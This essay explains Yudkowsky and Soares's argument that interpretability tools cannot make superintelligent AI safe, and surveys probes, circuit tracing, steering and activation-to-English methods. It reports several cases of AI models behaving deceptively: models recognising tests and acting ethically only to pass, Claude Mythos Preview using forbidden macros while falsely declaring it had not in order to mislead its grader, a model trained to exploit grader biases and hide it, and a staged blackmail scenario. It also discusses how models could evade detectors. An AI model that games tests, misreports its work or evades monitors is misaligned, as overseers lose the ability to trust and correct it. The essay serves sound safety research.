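# Yudkowsky and Soares on why interpretability would not make superintelligence safe

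## What do Yudkowsky and Soares say about interpretability?

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI system computes by examining its internals as well as its outputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, support this research but believe it will not make superintelligent AI safe. Some of their reasons concern how little today's tools can reveal. Others would apply even with far better tools, because they concern what anyone could do with the information.

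### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation in many stages, or layers. Text goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and hands the new list to the next layer. For a basic layer this comes to

$$a' = f(Wa)$$

where $a$ is the list coming in, $a'$ the list going out, $W$ a grid of multipliers and $f$ the fixed function. (A common choice of $f$, the ReLU, turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone.) The multipliers in $W$ are the network's *weights*, or parameters, and they stay the same whatever the input. The lists $a$ and $a'$ hold its *activations*, which differ from one input to the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ends this calculation with a probability for each word that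 might come next.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and sums up the error in a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

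$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the procedure is called gradient descent. Developers repeat it over an enormous amount of text, then continue training with other scores, such as human ratings of the model's answers. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the recipe is a very simple idea plus a great deal of data and hardware. He thinks it has left people in machine learning with a habit of checking whether the output is good without thinking about what happens inside the model.

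The loss also scores only the output, so training can produce any set of weights that lowers it, however convoluted the computation. This is why developers can print out every weight and activation and still not know what the numbers mean. On the page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, in their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have fully explained what any number in the program meant, because they had put each one there for a purpose.

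Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the full list of numbers is in a sense an explanation, but they think it is at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and a lecture on quantum fields would not help even if every word were true. The supplement also separates the question of what a model is thinking right now from the harder question of why it thinks that. Most interpretability research looks at activations, which bear on the first question, while weights bear on the second.

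### Ways of looking inside

The simplest tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to tell whether some concept is present. A 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains it with an imaginary network of three neurons, where a neuron is one position at which an activation can appear. Researchers feed the network many texts about cats and average the activations. If the average is [0.8, 0, 0.35], that list defines a direction. The probe measures how far a new set of activations points in that direction by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the list and adding the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] score about 0.67, and activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0] score 0.08, so the first text probably involves cats and the second probably does not. The same method with "lying" in place of "cats" produces a primitive lie detector. Anthropic, the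 company that makes Claude, has used a probe to estimate how often one of its models registered that it was being tested.

Researchers can use a probe to find only the concepts they thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* are meant to extract a list of concepts from a network without anyone naming them first. This is difficult because a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. In the toy version from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean *cat*, 1 and 3 mean *chair*, and 2 and 3 mean *bread*, and no neuron means anything alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. The list is long enough that each entry can in principle stand for one concept. Researchers call a pattern that goes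 with a recognisable concept a *feature*.

Knowing which features are active doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. To name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, a model has to identify France as an intermediate step, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Circuit tracing* is the attempt to map these steps by working out which components drive which others and how they produce the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as the long-term programme of Anthropic's interpretability team, which hoped to understand models fully by splitting them into components and working out how they interact. Over the past year the team has moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety uses. *Mechanistic interpretability* got its name from the ambition to reverse-engineer the whole computation, although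 people now use the term for nearly all methods in this family.

*Steering* means changing a model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. Researchers can use it to control a model and to check whether they have read the activations correctly, because a feature that really carries the concept "France" should affect the answer. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activations during the Eiffel Tower question, it answered for China. Astral Codex Ten also describes a scenario Anthropic staged in which Claude was about to lose most of its abilities and found emails exposing an affair of the employee responsible. Turning up a direction that the researchers associated with desperation made blackmail more likely, while turning up "calm" made Claude more likely to accept the loss.

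A newer method trains another AI to translate activations into plain English. It gives the most readable results, but the translator is itself a network whose workings nobody can explain.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it for the same reason they use interpretability, to catch a model planning something it should not. Strictly speaking, reading it is not interpretability in the sense above, because the chain of thought is output, but part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case applies to any detector of unwanted thinking, wherever it gets its evidence. The written reasoning may not contain everything that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to read activations directly.

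Yudkowsky's favourite example combines reading with steering. In late 2024, many language models said 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, took a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded which words and sentences most strongly activated each position inside it. They had another AI summarise those records in English. Then they asked the model the question, got the wrong answer, and looked up the positions that had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the summaries mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates in general, and Bible verses. If 9.9 and 9.11 are dates or verses, 9.11 does come later. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

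In the supplement, Yudkowsky recalls applauding hard at the end because it was the first time he had seen anyone find a stray influence inside a language model and remove it to fix a mistake. He adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

### The authors and what they mean by alignment

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked for over two decades on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Soares was its executive director and later became its president. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods.

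Yudkowsky and Soares use *alignment* to mean the technical problem of getting a very capable AI to steer toward the outcomes its makers intend, in practice and without catastrophe, even once it can think of strategies those makers never considered. The term does not refer to politeness or a refusal to discuss explosives, and it does not require perfection. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

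Yudkowsky does not think aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle. He supposes that people could build an aligned one in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. Without the textbook, researchers would need many attempts, and he thinks they won't get them. He calls the decisive moment the *first critical try*, meaning the first time an AI that is able to defeat its makers has a real chance to do so. Researchers can learn from weaker systems before then, but a bad enough failure at that point would leave nobody to learn from it. Most of what he and Soares say about interpretability is about what the research could contribute before that point.

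### The texts, from 2021 to 2025

The argument took shape in public debate, including the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of written discussions published by MIRI in which Yudkowsky and other researchers debated how difficult alignment is. The final discussion, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), is between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, with comments from Soares. A month after it appeared, on April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve alignment. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the announcement as only ostensibly a joke.

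Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, followed in June 2022. In the part on interpretability, he writes that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that a picture of where a model's attention falls doesn't show whether it was planning to kill anyone. Even if researchers knew that a medium-strength system had such a plan, they would not know how to build a stronger system without one. Humanity would then merely die "with more dignity", he writes, echoing the April announcement. In another entry he warns about training against a detector. In a later one he adds that an AI's thoughts may be too alien to translate into human terms, even if people could see past the numbers.

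Soares raised a different worry in a short post from spring 2023, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported the research and guessed that researchers were not yet close to insights that would make AI significantly more capable, but he expected them to stumble on such insights before their work was good enough to save anyone. He asked them to be prepared to keep such results private, or to share them only within a network of people committed to not using them to advance AI.

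Soares returned to the subject that October in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He treats interpretability as a foundation for a future science of artificial minds, and thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without such a science. But he also predicts that understanding a model's workings would reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks, and that cleaning it up would make the model more capable. In his view, the real test of even a mature science would come only when an AI first had the option of betraying its makers, in conditions that no laboratory could quite reproduce.

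*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, made the case for a general audience. Chapter 11 covers how AI companies approach alignment, and its online companion, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, lists the role of interpretability among the questions the book answers. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote of having no idea what was going on inside AI systems. The supplement's page on what experts understand is gentler. There, he and Soares describe a young field with real triumphs that has climbed one foot of a thousand-foot mountain. Their view of what interpretability could achieve has changed much less. They say that knowing what AIs are thinking would help alignment research enormously, but would still not let anyone arrange those thoughts as they liked.

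### Five separate claims

Taken together, these texts make five claims:

1. Today's tools recover only a small part of what a model computes, and far less than safety would require.
2. Finding out that a model has dangerous aims does not tell its makers how to build one without them.
3. Training a model until a detector stops flagging it favours unwanted thoughts that the detector misses, as well as better thoughts.
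4. A detector that works on today's models may fail on a much more capable one, at a point where nobody can correct the failure.
5. Better understanding of how models work will probably help developers make them more capable before it helps anyone align them.

Yudkowsky and Soares often don't separate these claims, and neither do their critics, but each can be true or false independently of the others. If a breakthrough allowed researchers to read every thought in a current model, it would answer the complaint that the tools read too little. It would not affect the claim about repair, which Yudkowsky introduces in *AGI Ruin* with the words "Even if we did know what was going on".

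The warning about training is narrower than the others because it applies only to training against a detector. A company could act on a detector's alarms without ever training against it, but it would still have to ask whether the detector would work on a far more capable successor. The claim about capabilities is about timing. Interpretability might eventually be able to make a superintelligence safe, but too late if the same discoveries had already let someone build an unsafe one.

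The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can measure how much of a model they can explain, and they can train a model against a probe and examine the result. No experiment on a weaker model directly settles whether a detector would still work at superhuman levels of ability. Whether understanding will speed up capabilities first depends largely on how the AI industry behaves.

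None of these five points is an argument for giving up interpretability research. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement, "We are fans of this field". In his spring 2023 post, Soares ranked interpretability among the best research that a large number of people can pursue step by step.

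## How much of a model can be read today, and how much would safety need?

In 2022, Yudkowsky complained in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, that nobody knew what was going on inside large models, and he gave a graph of attention as an example of an unhelpful result. Language models process each word partly by drawing on earlier words, and a calculation called attention sets how much weight each earlier word gets. Researchers can plot these weights. In "The trophy was heavy, so Anna put it down", the plot might show the model drawing mostly on "trophy" when it reaches "it". Yudkowsky wanted an answer to the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" The plot can't provide one because it shows where information came from, but not what the model did with it.

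Another entry in the essay explains why he wants an answer from inside the AI. An AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to mislead the people watching it, even about how intelligent it is, so its behaviour is poor evidence about whatever it has reason to hide.

### A guess and the standard behind it

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has covered between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the distance it must cover before it can deal with AI's main problems. Nobody has measured this distance or has a unit for measuring it. They also write that all the work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of Deep Blue, though they say they did not calculate that figure either. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people and 0.01 per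 cent as much money as the work of making AI more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares were partly responding to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the US President in a 2023 briefing that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning. The firm later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the US Senate, eventually conceded that it wasn't true. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have acknowledged how little the field understands.

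Deep Blue's engineers could explain every number in their program, rule out any other meaning for it, and predict with some confidence how the program would behave if they changed that number. The supplement contrasts this with biochemists who think a certain protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. Most findings about language models are more like what the biochemists know. If a feature correlates with deception in every text researchers have examined, they have learned something useful, but the feature may have other functions in texts they haven't examined.

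Researchers can see all of a language model's arithmetic but understand only a little of what it is for, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that current understanding is at the wrong level of abstraction. Someone can know everything about weights, activations and gradient descent and still be baffled when the model does something unexpected.

Safety may not require understanding a model as fully as Deep Blue's builders understood Deep Blue. One of the two guesses in the supplement is about how far interpretability is from what the big problems demand, and the other is about how far it is from complete legibility. Taken literally, the optimistic end of the range would mean that safety needs less than a twentieth of the understanding Deep Blue's builders had. The guesses are too rough to support such a specific figure, but they are consistent with a lower standard.

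Wiblin's introduction to his 2025 interview with Nanda says that picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time, should help people "muddle through" if they fill the gaps with other techniques. Nanda does not think this would amount to proof. In a passage quoted on the forum Tildes, in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic way for researchers to understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

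The usefulness of a tool that reads 90 per cent of a model's thoughts depends on whether its misses are random. If they are, a plan that comes up on ten separate occasions will almost certainly show on at least one of them. If the tool misses the same tenth of concepts every time, and the plan involves one of those concepts, repeating the reading won't help. Either kind of miss may be tolerable for debugging, but reading most of a model's thoughts cannot establish that it has no plan against its makers.

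### What the Transluce repair left unexplained

In the Transluce demonstration, researchers found activations associated with dates and Bible verses behind a small model's wrong answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This was a good result, but it fell far short of Deep Blue's standard. The team first looked up what the active positions usually went with, which gave them only a correlation. They then tested it by suppressing those activations. The model's answer was corrected, which was good evidence that it had been treating the numbers as dates or verses.

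Asking the model to explain its answer would not have worked, because chatbots of the time responded by arguing that 9.11 really was greater. The researchers instead debugged the thought directly. Yudkowsky applauded them for this, though he allows that someone in a company laboratory might have done something similar before.

He also noticed how much remained unknown, writing in the supplement that knowing "some related semantics" about millions of positions is not the same as knowing everything about the meaning of a single one. Transluce could tell that certain positions had to do with dates, but not what else they did, so it could not tell what else the repair might have damaged. It had not explained why training produced weights that involve dates and scripture in comparing decimals. Nor had anyone come closer to explaining how language models hold a conversation, which no AI could do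 for decades.

### Tracing a computation step by step

In March 2025 Anthropic published its first large set of circuit-tracing results, on its small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used gradients, the same kind of calculation that drives training, to estimate how much each feature active during a prompt contributed to a particular answer. They used these estimates to draw a graph of the steps from the prompt to the output.

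One prompt was the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before writing any of the second, it was already representing "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. This is a very modest form of planning, and an attention graph would not have revealed it. The field can now do better than Yudkowsky's example from 2022.

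The method had severe limits, though, which Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025). Even on short, simple prompts, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of the mechanisms it revealed might have been artefacts of the tools. Understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. If fifty words take three hours, a 10,000-word transcript, which an AI agent can easily produce in one task, would take 600 hours, even if the difficulty grows no faster than the length.

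### Why Google DeepMind stopped trying to read everything

Circuit tracing depends on having good features to trace, and these usually come from sparse autoencoders or close relatives of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations $a$ as

$$a = \sum_i f_i d_i + e$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active (zero for nearly all of them), and $e$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If $e$ were zero and every feature had a clear meaning, researchers would have a complete vocabulary for the model's activations.

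Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) judge that they made significant mistakes. They had measured progress by how small they could make the reconstruction error $e$ while keeping few features active, but nobody knew how a given amount of error affected understanding. The error also showed no sign of disappearing. Larger autoencoders picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in $e$, so $e$ contained real content as well as noise.

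The researchers learned more from trying sparse autoencoders on tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Using the features to make a model forget things also worked poorly. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding facts nobody had thought to look for, such as that models represent whether they have information about a given person. For questions researchers already knew how to ask, simpler methods usually worked better.

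Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might have contained something related to misalignment itself, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of exposing it, but they don't think this happened.

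In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Several obstacles remained. Models spread overlapping concepts across many layers. When researchers disable one component, others can partly take over its work, so the experiment can mislead them about what the component did. The behaviour that matters most for safety now unfolds over long chains of reasoning, with random sampling and calls to outside software at many points. Nanda and colleagues describe an approach they call pragmatic interpretability, in which a researcher picks a problem relevant to safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

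This strongly supports the claim that reading falls far short, because it comes from people who had good reason to hope otherwise. They describe networks as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in a model's behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Nearly all the field's successes concern the legible structure. They still think that understanding this structure may be enough for useful safety work, and they say that AGI can go well without near-complete reverse-engineering. They therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether safety requires understanding the tail. Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested was in the legible part, where a crude tool could reach it. It is much less clear whether every dangerous tendency will be there too.

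### Turning activations into English

An expert still has to interpret a feature or a graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of its earlier tools, which "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that produces paragraphs anyone can read.

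The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser $V$, receives a list of activations $a$ and writes a short description $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - R(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(a)$$

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

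The formula doesn't require $z$ to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote from the text alone. This step brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, about half its final value, so much of a description may be what a good reader would have guessed from the same text. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

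Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker, long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found them. In another case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and circuit tracing supported this.

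The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a case closer to Yudkowsky's question. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. According to the descriptions of its activations, the model was treating that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, an intention that appeared nowhere in what it wrote. The stakes were trivial, but researchers had read a plan to deceive from a leading model's activations. Anthropic reported the case in the model's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

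Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured how often Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. They took transcripts from sixteen evaluations, sampled fifty positions in each response, and flagged a transcript if the description of any position mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, this flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. Ten of the sixteen evaluations had rates above 5 per cent, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real use tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the method was detecting something real.

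In the sixteenth evaluation, a staged scenario tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the model's own text did. The fifty samples had mostly missed the relevant sentences, and even descriptions taken right next to those sentences did not mention a test.

The descriptions also make false statements about the text at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce that rate. One description, for a passage on Korean royal records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several positions are more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter for safety.

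In a further experiment, the result depended on which layer of the network the researchers read. They gave an AI investigator a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of an automated grader and to hide that it was doing so. With the new tool, the investigator could find this motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not help. But the tool had to read from a layer just before the middle of the network. When it read from two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but never the motive behind them. The researchers knew which layer to use because earlier work on the same model had already located the motive.

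The verbaliser's output might also include inferences that go beyond what the activations contain, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. The output describes what the model is representing at one point, but not the procedure that produced that representation. The verbaliser is therefore a big advance in learning what an AI is thinking but a small one in learning why, two questions that the supplement separates.

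### Two more optimistic results

In July 2026 Anthropic published a book-length paper on a set of patterns it calls the J-space. According to the feed summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the paper found that Claude maintains a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Anthropic was drawing an analogy with one theory of conscious thought, though *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) observes that many people took the finding as a claim that Claude is conscious.

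The work introduced a new reading tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at an earlier stage of a calculation would change each number at a later stage. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get a fixed rule for translating a layer's activations into concepts. Applying the rule takes one multiplication per layer, so it needs far less computation than having a second model write paragraphs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably brings out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, mostly by discarding the positions that add noise.

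Reading the small set well could matter far more than its size suggests if elaborate planning has to pass through it, and the 90 per cent standard would then be the wrong measure. But if the automatic processing can advance a plan partway without the small set, the lens would leave most of the problem unsolved.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the pessimists in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary design improvements,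 and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises a companion study by Goodfire of language models. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that a small number of neurons do most of the work at any moment. Most neurons also seem to have a single job. The same post points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their models, whose designs are secret, although it expects some of the work to carry over.

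If Cammarata is right, the supplement's remark about millions of positions, none of them fully understood, will need revising. Understanding neurons would still fall far short of understanding a model, just as a person could know what every transistor in a computer does and have no idea what program is running. An average loss figure also doesn't show where the missing 2.9 per cent lies. It could be spread thinly over everything or concentrated in the rare behaviour that safety researchers most want to explain.

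### Is reading keeping pace?

Yudkowsky's "no idea" was an exaggeration by 2025 and is false now. Researchers can often find out what a leading model is representing at a given moment, including things that do not appear in its output, and companies act on these findings before releasing a model. Researchers can also partly answer his example question now. If a model is thinking about deceiving its grader in a transcript they have chosen to examine, they have a fair chance of seeing it, but they cannot examine a model and conclude that no such thoughts occur anywhere in it.

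The supplement predicts that this gap will persist, because each generation of models brings a large jump in complexity and interpretability seems unlikely to catch up at its current pace. The evidence on model size alone is more encouraging. Sparse autoencoders still worked when researchers scaled them up to frontier models. The plain-language method explained less of the variance in Opus 4.6 than in the two smaller Haiku models, yet its descriptions of Opus 4.6 scored highest on four of five tests of usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that they did not train the three systems in comparable ways, so this result is only a hint that bigger models are not simply becoming unreadable.

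The amount of computation required is a bigger problem. The fraction of variance explained rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so if one improvement takes ten times as much training, the next of the same size takes a hundred times the original amount. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take five million tokens, and the researchers consider doing this for much longer transcripts impractical. They also rule out running the method on every token while a new model is in training. Probes and sparse autoencoders need little enough computation that they might be used this way, but they reveal less.

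AI systems may be able to take over some of the human labour. The investigator in the hidden-motive experiment was a Claude model, and Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments on neurons in bulk. That could remove the need for several hours of expert work on each short prompt, but it would also mean trusting one model's account of another.

Tools for reading activations must now take on work that people could once do by reading English. In the December 2026 update on the Anthropic team's priorities, Lindsey points to OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5.2 is also better at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's team now spends much of its time on investigations after the fact, including of cases where Claude attacked real computer systems, and it is good at finding out what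 a model was thinking in one known incident. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved most of their effort away from full reverse-engineering, so few people with access to the largest models are still working towards the kind of understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had.

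## If a model is found to be misaligned, why could its makers not fix it?

Even a tool that reads only part of a model will sometimes catch it planning something its makers did not intend. The natural response is to discard that model and train another. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, ranked this first among the ways his field could help with safety when he led a research team at OpenAI. Hubinger, also a safety researcher, wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

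Under Olah's plan, developers would use every interpretability tool they had to check what an AI had learned before releasing it. If it had learned some dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard it and try again. Olah called this second attempt a mulligan, after the free repeat of a bad shot in golf. His team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the alteration from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. The plan required that the AI not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

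In the MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that plans of this kind can fail even if the audit succeeds. He imagines that DeepMind correctly reads a medium-strength system, learns that it is planning to kill everyone, and refuses to run it, but two years later Facebook AI Research destroys the world with its own system. DeepMind's discovery doesn't prevent this because it doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't planning to kill everyone. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the technical part of this point more mildly: reading an AI's mind "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking".

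In Yudkowsky's story, DeepMind doesn't know how to make a safe system and can't stop someone else from running an unsafe one. Better science could solve the first problem without solving the second, while a binding agreement among developers could solve only the second.

### How much a second attempt is worth

The value of trying again depends on how often the training recipe produces a good model. Suppose it does so with probability $p$, and that the audit catches a misaligned model with probability $d$ and never flags an aligned one. If developers retrain until a model passes, the chance that they end up with a misaligned one is

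$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{(1-p)(1-d)+p}$$

Suppose an audit catches 90 per cent of misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, about 9 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If one run in ten does, the figure is 47 per cent, and if one in a hundred does, it is 91 per cent. If no run does, every model that passes is misaligned. Olah's plan therefore suits developers whose methods already work fairly often. Yudkowsky thinks those methods would hardly ever work for superintelligence, in which case a better audit would mostly mean that developers discard more models.

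To train a better-aligned model, developers would have to know what to change in the training process. The MIRI essay says that developers can train behaviour that a score can measure, but that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen property inside a system or verifying that it is there. The interpretability company Goodfire similarly compares a current training run to a very expensive lottery ticket, for which developers guess the numbers and find out afterwards what they have won.

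Goodfire thinks that interpretability can change this, and so did Olah. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he hoped that researchers who understood why their models worked would start designing them deliberately. He compared the field to people who have only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood, and who may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge until they see a proper structural analysis. This replies directly to Yudkowsky, because it treats an audit as a way to learn how to make the next attempt better, as well as a test of the last one. But researchers would have to learn why a model went wrong, which they could not do from an alarm that showed only that something was wrong.

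### The choices after an alarm

The simplest response to a misaligned model is to stop using it. Developers can do this without knowing how to build a better one, but they need enough theory to recognise that a warning sign is serious. The supplement's page *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI companies with OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told its critics that it would see a failure coming. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives before its hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

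A plan to deceive described in English is easier to interpret than a strain reading. But the same page points out that nobody can tell how much of the misbehaviour in laboratory tests is strategic thinking and how much is a model playing a wicked AI. A company in a hurry can always dismiss a particular alarm as role-play, and it may usually be right.

Stopping also leaves competitors free to continue. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI essay that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He adds that even if all the big developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in chips and algorithms also stopped everywhere.

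A developer who wants to keep the model can retrain it, but this requires a score that a safe model would get and a dangerous one would not. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone has such a score, because an AI that understands its situation could behave just as well in order to mislead its makers. Using a detector's output as the score creates a different problem, since the model may learn to evade the detector. He also considers rehearsing the real danger by giving a weak AI an apparent chance to overpower its programmers and training it not to try. He expects this to produce "not-particularly-coherent local patches" to the AI's thinking, which would break once a superintelligence was thinking very different thoughts.

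Editing or steering the model requires more of its makers, who have to know where in the network the unwanted aim is, what else the same numbers do, and what to put in its place. The Transluce researchers could stop a small model from treating 9.11 as a date because they had found the activations responsible and everybody knew the right answer. Nobody has a similarly agreed right answer for what the aims of a superintelligence should be.

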